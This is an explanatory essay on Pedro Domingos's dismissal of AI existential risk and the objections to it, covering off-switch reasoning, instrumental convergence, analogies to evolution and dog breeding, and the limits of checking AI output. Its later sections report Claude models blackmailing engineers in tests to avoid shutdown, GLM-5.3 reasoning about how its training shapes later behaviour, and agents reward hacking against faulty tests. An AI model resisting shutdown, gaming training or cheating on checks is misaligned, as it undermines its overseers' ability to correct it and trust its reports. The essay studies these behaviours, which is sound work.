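# Criticisms of Pedro Domingos's commentary on AI risk, and his replies

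## Who Pedro Domingos is and what he says about AI risk

Pedro Domingos, born in Lisbon in 1965, is a computer scientist who has spent his career on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve by finding patterns in data. He joined the University of Washington in 1999 and has been professor emeritus there since 2020. Since at least 2015 he has argued publicly that people greatly exaggerate the danger of machines taking over. That view has drawn critics, some of whom object to his arguments and others to his manner.

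Researchers know Domingos best for Markov logic networks, a way of combining logic with probability. In ordinary logic, a rule such as "friends of smokers smoke" is false if it has a single exception. A Markov logic network gives each rule a numerical weight, so a situation that breaks the rule is less probable but not impossible. In his curriculum vitae, Domingos lists the SIGKDD Innovation Award (2014), a prize for data mining research, and the John McCarthy Award of the main international AI conference (2019). He also lists a job as head of machine learning research at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw in 2018–19. He reached a general audience with *The Master Algorithm* (2015), in which he describes the rival schools of machine learning and proposes that a single algorithm could one day learn anything from data. In 2024 he published *2040*, a satire of Silicon Valley.

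The dispute concerns existential risk from AI, meaning the possibility that AI causes human extinction or that people survive but permanently lose control over the future. Many researchers who take this possibility seriously work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Intentions are hard to write down, but training requires an exact goal. This goal is given by the objective function, a formula that scores outcomes, and training adjusts the system to make the score as high (or as low) as possible. For a spam filter, the formula might count the messages that land in the wrong folder, and training would adjust the filter to minimize that count.

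### His two reasons for calm

Domingos summarized his position in *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. The hosts asked him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human intelligence. He replied that he would not get carried away with fears of it, for two reasons.

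One was the distance to human-level AI. "We've come a thousand miles, but there's a million more to go," he said, and he attributed talk of its imminent arrival to ignorance of the field's history. In his view, the pioneers underestimated the problem and newcomers still do. He recalled the story that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, gave a student computer vision to solve as a summer project. Fifty years later, Domingos said, nobody had solved it.

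His other reason, which he called subtler and ultimately more important, was that AGI would be no cause for panic even if it were imminent. He argued that people hear the word "intelligence", attribute emotions, consciousness and a will to power to the machine, and conclude that it will outcompete humanity as a species. He called AI "just a very powerful tool" and said that anyone who wants to use it to cure cancer should want it to be as intelligent as possible. He added the condition "provided that we stay in control", which he thought was easy to meet because people choose the objective function and checking an answer is far easier than finding one.

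He thought projection explained much more than fears of a takeover. He told ITIF that people project their existing worries onto AI, so a libertarian sees Big Brother in it and a progressive activist sees bias. He partly blamed the field's name, comparing it to the title of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which is apt but can lead readers to imagine motives that aren't there.

This diagnosis fairly describes much popular talk about AI, but it is a weaker argument than it seems, because explaining why people believe something doesn't show whether it is true. It counts only against fears that depend on the machine having feelings or ambitions. The main theoretical case for existential risk is based on a system's goals and doesn't require it to have emotions. Domingos may have seen this gap himself, since he went straight on to the separate arguments about control.

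His best-known line on the subject appears in *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, a news item that his department, UW CSE, posted in April 2015 about an article in the campus newspaper. He dismisses the worry that machines are getting too smart and may take over, and says the problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world." He makes the same point in *The Master Algorithm*, which came out later that year.

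Domingos is making a serious point with the joke. Software already helps decide who gets a loan and which job applications a recruiter reads, and it does so without common sense. He worries about the harm that unintelligent systems do now, and his remedy is to make them smarter. In a 2018 essay for *Scientific American*, he warned that AI systems are prone to follow orders to the letter and so to deliver "precisely what we asked for instead of what we actually wanted." Alignment researchers would recognise this as the problem they work on, but they disagree with him about the remedy. Domingos thinks systems take orders too literally because they lack intelligence, so making them more intelligent would help. Alignment researchers expect a system with a badly chosen objective to do more damage if it is more capable.

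### How far away human-level AI looks in late 2026

Domingos told ITIF that there is a limit to what deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks behind today's chatbots, can accomplish, and "that ceiling is far below AGI." He qualified this with "or at least with the kind of deep learning that we have today." He said that AI was in its Galileo phase and would need a hundred Newtons, and that the really large effects would come from techniques nobody had yet invented.

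He was much more careful about dates. He accepted that AGI is possible in principle, since the brain is physical and whatever it does could be written as a program, but he said that anybody who predicts the date with confidence "is probably making it up". He thought a fairly simple learning algorithm might get most of the way there, and that someone might find it within ten years, but that it might also take a hundred years or never happen. This uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the milestones, because someone who thinks the decisive discovery could come within a decade is in a poor position to reassure others that AGI is "still very far away".

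Later events have weakened the confident half of what he said. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude, the company's language model, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Bernhard Riemann linked the distribution of prime numbers, which thin out irregularly among larger numbers, to the behaviour of what is now called the zeta function. His hypothesis, proposed in 1859, specifies where that function can equal zero. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years, and Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that there is a $1 million prize for a correct proof.

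Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code rather than a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checking programs had accepted the proof.

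This is difficult to reconcile with a ceiling far below human-level intelligence. Domingos could reply with a point he made in the same interview, that white-collar work is easier for AI than blue-collar work. He said people need college for the things evolution did not make them good at, and that the really hard thing is to work on a construction site without tripping over. By that reasoning, machines should be able to prove a theorem in number theory well before they can do plumbing, and the proof reveals little about how close they are to matching other human abilities.

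AI research is a more awkward case for him because it bears on how quickly the remaining inventions might arrive. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also stressed that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured where such agents succeed and fail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, and failed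 at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. These agents are not equivalent to human researchers, but they don't look like a technology that stalled a million miles short.

Whether the ceiling claim was false depends on how much weight the words "that we have today" can bear. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress:

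- pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text
- reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task
- test-time compute, which gives a model more computation to reason with before it answers
- agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long job

The language models of 2021 relied mostly on pretraining, so a defender of Domingos can say that the field got past the old limits with new ideas, and that he had expected such innovations. He even named the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as a real novelty. This defence supports his literal claim but not the impression he gave of how far off such progress was, because the later techniques build on the kind of network he was describing and did not require a replacement for it.

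Well-placed people disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Andrew Ng, the founding lead of the Google Brain research team, said in February 2026 that it is "many decades away". Part of the gap comes from definitions. In PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, Ng defines AGI as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. This is close to Domingos's contrast between the construction site and the college. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, but AGI Society's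 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. Even the results of a single test can be disputed. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments in which a program must work out the goal for itself, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

The recent record of forecasters gives some reason to distrust long estimates. Todd scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Eighteen months is too short to show that Ng's estimate of decades is wrong, but the results weaken the assumption, which Domingos makes in his appeal to history,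 that the longer estimate is the informed one.

None of these people was answering Domingos, and he does not appear to have revised his estimate since 2021. It seems fair to say that his caution about dates has held up but his talk of a million miles has not. His reassurance now has to rest mainly on his other reason, that even a very intelligent machine would stay under human control.

### What he concedes, and what critics say

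Domingos told ITIF that the fears about AI were "very overblown", but in the same sentence he said that it is important to keep an eye on things and that "certain people should certainly be thinking about the possible scenarios". He could imagine hackers trying to build an evil AI, and wanted a cyber police to deal with them. He also proposed that society set constraints which the objective functions of AI systems must satisfy, and that the government run its own AIs to watch the others, as already happens in parts of finance. Six years earlier, UW CSE had summarised him and his colleague Dan Weld as believing that AI with multipurpose intelligence would require safeguards, although it was a long way off.

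These remarks count against the charge that he has only mocked the other side, but he concedes little in them. He did not say who the "certain people" are or what should happen if one of their scenarios began to look likely. Someone can also accept that a few specialists should study a danger and still mock everyone else who mentions it.

Domingos faces two kinds of criticism. The first is that his arguments fail, because choosing a machine's objective does not ensure control over it and because its work is often hard to check. Few published criticisms of this kind name him, and most of the relevant objections come from people writing about AI risk in general. The second kind is personal. His critics complain that on X he ridicules people who fear AI instead of arguing with them.

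## The claim that AI has no will of its own

Domingos gave his fullest account of why he thinks machines will stay under human control in *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (Scientific American, 2018). Machines are unlikely to enslave or exterminate humanity, he wrote, "because they have no will of their own." People give an AI system its goal, such as finding the shortest route from a hotel to an airport. The system has a lot of freedom in how it reaches the goal and improves with experience, but "the goals remain unchanged", and solutions that make no progress towards them are discarded. People can also impose constraints, such as obeying the rules of the road, and check the results. He concluded that AI is no more likely to turn on people "than your hand is to slap you."

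This argument claims both that a machine's goal is whatever people chose and that a machine whose goal people chose will stay under their control. The main theoretical objection is to the claim about control, while recent experiments on language models cast doubt on the claim about goals.

### Russell's off-switch argument

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the standard reply to this kind of reassurance in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He criticises several sceptics by name, including Andrew Ng, Steven Pinker and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but he doesn't mention Domingos. Of the sceptics he criticises, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, comes closest to Domingos's position. LeCun said that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one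 in.

Russell agrees with Domingos that greater intelligence doesn't give a machine new goals. He accepts, for example, that making a self-driving car a better driver won't lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. Like Domingos, he expects a machine to keep pursuing the objective people gave it, but this worries him because he thinks people can't write down everything they care about, and the machine will pursue what they did write down, mistakes included. He argues that a highly intelligent machine will also stop people from switching it off, even if it has no wish to live, because it can't reach its goal once it is off.

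Suppose a machine is certain to complete its task if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 90%, and disabling the switch would raise that to 100%. A machine that always takes the course most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch. It doesn't need fear or ambition to do so, and the result is the same whether the task is curing cancer or sorting the mail.

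More computing power, more money and fewer people able to interfere would raise the chance of success at almost any task. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals would therefore share intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If the thesis is right, Domingos could be correct that machines have no will of their own but wrong that this makes them safe.

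The result depends on the numbers. If tampering with the switch carried a 20% risk that the operators would notice and end the project, the machine's chance of success would fall to 0.8, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a route planner, which has no information about its switch. It applies to a system that understands its situation and would probably not be caught if it interfered. The very intelligent systems that Domingos told ITIF nobody needs to fear fit this description.

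His best answer is probably that people set the machine's constraints. If they can require a car to obey the rules of the road, they can forbid a machine to touch its off switch. But they would also have to anticipate other ways it could avoid shutdown, such as copying itself to another computer or talking the operator out of pressing the button. Domingos's own article gives a reason to doubt that people are good at this. He warns that AIs take instructions too literally, and advises readers to think twice before telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time "at all costs". That car would have no will of its own and would be pursuing exactly the goal its passenger chose.

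### The DNA analogy

Domingos also used DNA to argue to ITIF that people can control something more intelligent than they are. DNA controls the plants and animals it creates, he said, even though it understands nothing about them and they are far more intelligent than it is. He said people could control a more intelligent machine in the same way, by determining its objective function.

Contraception is an obvious difficulty for the analogy. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, and it gave people a desire for sex, which for most of history produced children. People then found ways to satisfy that desire without having children. If human beings are the machines in the analogy, they kept the drive that natural selection gave them and used their intelligence to get around its purpose.

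Others have defended the analogy, though not on Domingos's behalf. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution succeeded by its own measure, because human intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes in the world. It adds that if intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out this way. A commenter discussing another essay, *the evolution argument sucks*, takes a middle position. People have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, the commenter says, so whether this counts as alignment is a matter of interpretation.

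Domingos's argument requires control, which is a higher standard than profitability. If a company's machines followed its instructions only when doing so suited their other interests, the company would not say it controlled them, even if it made a profit.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) also makes a good case for dropping the comparison altogether. Animals do most of their learning within a lifetime, over billions of steps, and lose all of it when they die. Evolution then slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits, depending on which animals reproduced. AI training has no such break, since it changes the network directly and keeps the changes. Quintin Pope was arguing against pessimists who use human evolution to predict that AI will suddenly become much more capable and escape its makers' intentions. But his objection weakens Domingos's argument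 from DNA as much as the pessimists' argument from contraception, because if evolution is a poor guide to training, neither example shows whether machines will slip out of control.

Domingos took the idea further in *There Are No Infinities, Utility Functions, Neurosymbolic*, a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode with host Tim Scarfe, released on 30 December 2022. He said that people do what their genes tell them, genes do what evolution tells them, and evolution does what the laws of physics tell it. He was defending the creativity of language models, and the point is reasonable in that context. It would be useless as an account of control, because a machine that wiped out its makers would also be obeying the laws of physics.

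### Leventov's criticism of the podcast interview

Roman Leventov criticised that interview in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. His comment is one of the few published criticisms to name Domingos. He found it "sad to see" that Domingos and Scarfe "strawman the problem" by reducing it to utility maximisation, the idea that an AI acts to make a single score as high as possible. Leventov said that LessWrong's own members regard this idea as refuted, and cited a popular post there as evidence.

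Leventov also criticised Domingos's answer when Scarfe asked about instrumental convergence. Domingos called paperclip maximisation silly, referring to a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. Leventov thought Domingos had probably misunderstood the question, since instrumental convergence doesn't require a utility maximiser. In his view, it also arises in systems designed to minimise a quantity called energy, which is lower when the system predicts its surroundings well. People make the world harder to predict, so such a system might kill them or confine them to a narrow, predictable way of life.

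Leventov's remaining objection was to Domingos's description of AIs as merely tools. He follows active inference, a theory in which every persisting thing is an agent that acts to keep its surroundings predictable. He thinks existing technology already has this effect, and that people who rely on systems like ChatGPT will come to think and behave more alike, much as Instagram has pushed users towards a single standard of beauty.

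The strawman charge is only partly fair. Domingos didn't invent the utility maximiser to make his opponents look foolish. He thinks about all AI in terms of objective functions, and Russell builds his case for danger on a machine with a fixed objective and uses the paperclip example himself. Nor did Domingos simply call the example silly. In the interview he gave Machine Learning Street Talk three reasons:

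- A real system should have a much richer utility function than a count of paperclips, and people will never finish improving it.
- People should add hard constraints that the machine may not break in pursuit of its goal, which he compared to terms with infinite weight.
- A million other AIs would be pursuing goals of their own, so no paperclip maker could gain enough power to do the damage. He called this his main reason.

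But Leventov is right that these replies miss instrumental convergence. A machine with a richer goal still can't achieve it while switched off, and whoever writes the hard constraints would have to think of everything in advance. The point about rivals is the most interesting, because competing AIs might hold each other in check. That wouldn't ensure that people stayed in charge of any of them, though, and competition usually makes resources more valuable to each competitor.

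His complaint about tools is weaker. If every persisting thing is an agent, calling an AI an agent doesn't show whether it is dangerous. The off-switch argument applies only to a system that compares courses of action and picks the one that best serves its goal. Domingos's own route planner does this in a small way, so calling a system a tool doesn't show whether it is dangerous either.

### Learning the objective

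Domingos and his critics nearly agree on how AIs should arrive at their goals. He told Scarfe that AIs should spend half their time working out what their utility function should be and the other half maximising it, and he credited Russell with the idea. Leventov thought this right "on a really crude level". Domingos complained that developers today write a function in one line and then use enormous computing power to maximise it. His example was social media companies, which use AI to maximise engagement and ignore too much else. Russell gives nearly the same example, of algorithms that raise the number of clicks by manipulating people's preferences.

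In the 2018 article, Domingos treated machines' fixed goals as a reason not to worry. By the end of 2022 he wanted machines to revise their goals continually, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier position. He doesn't seem to have presented this as a change of mind.

Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* differs from the half-and-half version in a way that matters for control. He wants machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which stay uncertain what those preferences are, even while acting. Suppose such a machine has a plan it thinks is 80% likely to be good for people, with a value of 10, and 20% likely to be bad, with a value of −20. If it disables its switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it leaves the switch alone, and its operator would stop the plan only if it were bad, the expected value is 8, so the machine does better by letting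 people stop it.

The machine loses that incentive once it is no longer uncertain. If it is sure its plan is good, disabling the switch has an expected value of 10, while leaving it working has an expected value of 9 if there is a 10% chance that the operator will stop the machine by mistake. Whether Domingos's machine would resist shutdown therefore depends on how it behaves in the half of its time that it spends maximising. If it treats its latest estimate of the utility function as settled, it has the same reason to resist as the fixed-goal machine in the original off-switch problem. If it remains uncertain while it acts, he and Russell are proposing much the same thing. He may well have meant the latter, since "half their time" sounds like a figure of speech.

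### His answers in 2023

Domingos returned to the question in September 2023 on the Portuguese podcast 45 Graus, in an episode titled *O que falta para a Inteligência Artificial nos superar?* ("What does AI still need in order to surpass us?"). He told the host, José Maria Pimentel, that intelligence and control are completely different things, and that people could fully control even an infinite intelligence through its objective function. He described machine learning as accelerated evolution, in which the programs that don't serve people die out in every generation. He said that nobody lies awake worrying that the dog will kill them, because people bred dogs from wolves, and that people shape robots far more thoroughly than they ever shaped dogs.

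Pimentel pointed out that some dogs do attack their owners, occasionally because of a brain tumour. Domingos called that a malfunction and no reason to give up dogs. Earlier in the conversation he had said it was physically and mathematically impossible for a properly designed machine to turn evil spontaneously. When questioned, he said it was only extremely improbable, since programs have bugs and radiation can flip bits in a computer's memory. He put the chance at 0.001% and acknowledged that others say 0.1% or 10%, but didn't explain how he had arrived at his figure.

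Pimentel also argued that even a tiny risk deserves attention if humanity can't recover from the result. Domingos agreed that such a fear isn't absurd, but he thought the potential benefits far outweighed the danger and that AI was much more likely to save humanity from extinction than to cause it. But even his own figure of 0.001%, if it refers to the death of everyone, amounts to 80,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

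Domingos himself raised the objection that even if people set a system's goals, the system chooses the sub-goals, which is where instrumental convergence can arise. Pimentel added that the system might also misinterpret the goals. Domingos replied only to Pimentel's point, saying that misinterpretation is stupidity and that the cure is more intelligence.

Russell had already answered a similar argument from Brooks, who thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that the program might understand the trouble but would have no reason to avoid it if its objective left it out. A machine that disables its off switch to finish its task hasn't misinterpreted anything. Domingos has a good remedy for systems that misunderstand what people mean, and current language models are much better at understanding this than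 older software. But a machine that understands what people want won't necessarily act on it.

### Whether trained goals hold

The argument so far has assumed, with Domingos, that the machine pursues the goal people chose. That is a safe assumption for a route planner, where a programmer writes the goal into the software, but less so for a language model. A language model's objective function scores its outputs during training, and the result is a network whose behaviour earned good scores. Training weeds out what scores badly, as Domingos says, but it can't distinguish between two networks that behave identically for different reasons.

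Several results from 2026 bear on this claim, though none is a reply to Domingos. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents discussing how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. They found that two models given the same fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen beforehand.

An earlier generation of Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to correct this. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised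 people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked better still, and the improvement carried over more widely. After training on near-copies of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from those it had trained on.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model resorted to blackmail because it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in its training text, many of them probably from science fiction. That would be a different cause from the one in Russell's off-switch argument, which the blackmail seems to illustrate. In 2018 Domingos blamed Hollywood for giving people the wrong idea about AI, and it now seems that such stories can also affect how AI models behave.

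These results give Domingos some support, since they show that people can greatly change how a model behaves. But they don't support his picture of a goal that stays fixed once people set it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model directly on the situations in a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common in general.

A finding from the safety organisation Apollo Research raises a problem for the dog analogy in particular. Selective breeding worked on wolves partly because no wolf could work out what the breeder was selecting for and pretend to be tame. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its later training. For example, it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions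 more likely in future. It did this unprompted, in test environments that didn't mention training. The goals it was protecting appeared to be ones it thought its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals, and act on them later.

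## The claim that people can easily check what AI produces

People might stay in control of a machine by checking its work before they use it, even if they can't be sure what goal training has given it. Domingos wrote in Scientific American that "humans get to check" that the machine's output satisfies their objectives. He told ITIF that AI is all about solving NP-complete problems, which take a very long time to solve but very little time to check. People could therefore apply "infinite intelligence" to a problem and still judge the result, he said, because checking is "far, far, far easier than actually solving the problem."

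### Hard to solve, easy to check

Suppose someone asks which of the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 sum to 9. Anyone offered 4 and 5 can check the answer with one addition (2, 3 and 4 would also work). Finding an answer by blind search may mean trying up to 2⁶ = 64 selections, since each of the six numbers is either in or out. With 60 numbers there are about 10¹⁸ selections, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 36 years to try them all. Checking a proposed answer would still take at most 59 additions.

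Computer scientists count a check as quick if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check that quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for solving any of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. They include the number puzzle and many scheduling and packing problems.

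Domingos said that these problems take exponential time to solve, meaning that the work multiplies with each item added, but nobody has proved this. Whether a polynomial-time method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Most specialists expect the answer to be no. In a 2002 poll cited in Princeton University lecture slides, 61 respondents thought no such method exists and 9 thought one does. Domingos's error does little to weaken his argument, because control depends on fast checking, and checking would stay fast even if solving were fast too.

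*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the unreliability of today's generative AI. Finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, so it wouldn't matter if the source of the pair was usually wrong.

No published critic seems to have challenged Domingos by name on whether people can check what AI produces, so the case against him has to come from more general arguments. Critics have attacked his use of NP-completeness, but over a different claim. In *The Master Algorithm* he argued that NP-complete problems are all in a sense the same problem, and took this as a sign that one algorithm could learn everything. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (SIAM News, 2015)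 and thought the example pointed the opposite way, since there are probably tens of thousands of different algorithms for particular NP-complete problems. A 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, also titled *The Master Algorithm*, objected that a true master algorithm would be powerful enough to break cryptography. Neither review disputes that people can control AI, and Davis agreed with Domingos that computers won't develop their own goals and exterminate or enslave people.

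### Tasks that have no quick check

Many of the things people want from AI are not known to be in NP. If a chess program labels a move as a forced win, one likely sequence of moves doesn't prove it, because the opponent may play something else. A full proof needs an answer to every possible defence. Chess on an n-by-n board provably takes exponential time to solve in general, and nobody knows a quick way to check a claimed win. Planning in general is also thought to be harder than NP, partly because some plans are enormously long. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from peg to peg, takes about 10¹⁸ moves with 60 discs, so checking the solution move by move would take as long as the blind search through 60 numbers.

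Domingos could answer that people rarely need this kind of certainty. For example, they can judge a chess program by whether it wins. He could also draw a better reply from complexity theory than the one he gave. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power can test claims about planning problems, among others, by putting random questions to a far more powerful machine. If the claim is false, the checker will almost certainly catch the machine in an inconsistency. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise something cleverer than themselves, but it applies only to questions with an exact mathematical form.

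Much of what people want can't be specified as exactly as "sums to 9". A city that asks an AI for a good transport policy, for example, can't look up whether it got one. It could count any policy that shortens the average journey by 10% as good, which would be easy to check, but a policy might pass that test by making travel so unpleasant for the old and the ill that they stay at home. Whoever does the checking has to notice what the test leaves out, and this is as difficult as choosing the right goal in the first place.

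Even when a goal is clear, checking whether it has been met can be slow. Domingos's example was a cure for cancer, and doctors find out whether a drug works by giving it to patients and waiting, often for years. In his defense, society has always relied on slow and imperfect checks of experts whose work most people can't follow. Such checks may be good enough, but that is a much weaker claim than the one Domingos made.

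His argument also assumes that people can check what an AI produces before it has any effect. They can inspect a route before anyone drives it, but they can find out whether a self-driving car obeys the rules of the road, the constraint he mentioned in 2018, only by letting it drive, even if that is in a simulator or on a test track. AI agents are more like the car, because they run code and send messages as they work. It is also not easy to keep AI in the role of an adviser. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, points out that somebody will soon ask the adviser which action is best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and run the process in a loop.

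People can insist on approving any step that can't be undone, and this is probably Domingos's best answer. But each approval uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and a person who approves a hundred harmless-looking steps may not see their combined effect.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics gives Domingos his strongest evidence. Readers can trust a proof they could not have found, or even followed, if a computer has checked every step. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, the most popular language for such proofs among mathematicians. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) explains that people need to trust only a small core program, and that they can export a proof and run it through independent checkers. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as easing a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result. According to *Lean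 for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), AI has now made it practical for mathematicians to check their own papers this way.

AI companies have started to supply such checks with their results. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* put the total computing cost at roughly $2,000. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

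OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, so the episode counts less against Domingos than it might seem to. It mostly shows how useful a good check is and how often one is missing even in mathematics, since more than half of the released manuscripts came without one.

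Xena also explains that even when the code is available, a person still has to check that it states what the author meant, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. The post gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

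An expert can spot the mistake in the statement of Fermat's theorem at a glance, but other statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume so.

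OpenAI's December 2026 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, requires the same care. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to settle the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers claim infinitely many.

### When checking means doing the work again

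Physics has no equivalent of Lean, the proof-checking software, for most of its calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, each with a numerical answer that was hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

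Astra had at first seemed to do worse, because the grading simply compared its answers with the specialists' own, and on several more problems the two didn't match. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in every one of these cases.

This partly supports Domingos, because people did eventually establish who was right. But the quick comparison was only as reliable as the answer key, and producing the key required solving the problem. For a calculation like this, an independent check may take nearly as much work as the original. If a machine does the work for $3 and an expert needs most of a day to confirm it, checking the answer costs more than producing it, the reverse of what Domingos described.

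### Reward hacking

A machine may also learn to score well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, if a programmer tests an addition program only on 2 + 2, a program that always prints 4 will pass.

Nothing like this can happen with the number puzzle, because any selection that adds up to 9 is a solution. Software tests, however, try a program on only a few inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. A more intelligent system is better at finding real solutions, but also at finding the gaps in the test. So "infinite intelligence", which is safe when the check is perfect, could be dangerous when the check has gaps.

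In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid studied what happens when AI agents can see one another cheat. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it.

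When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, and told them that the record would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

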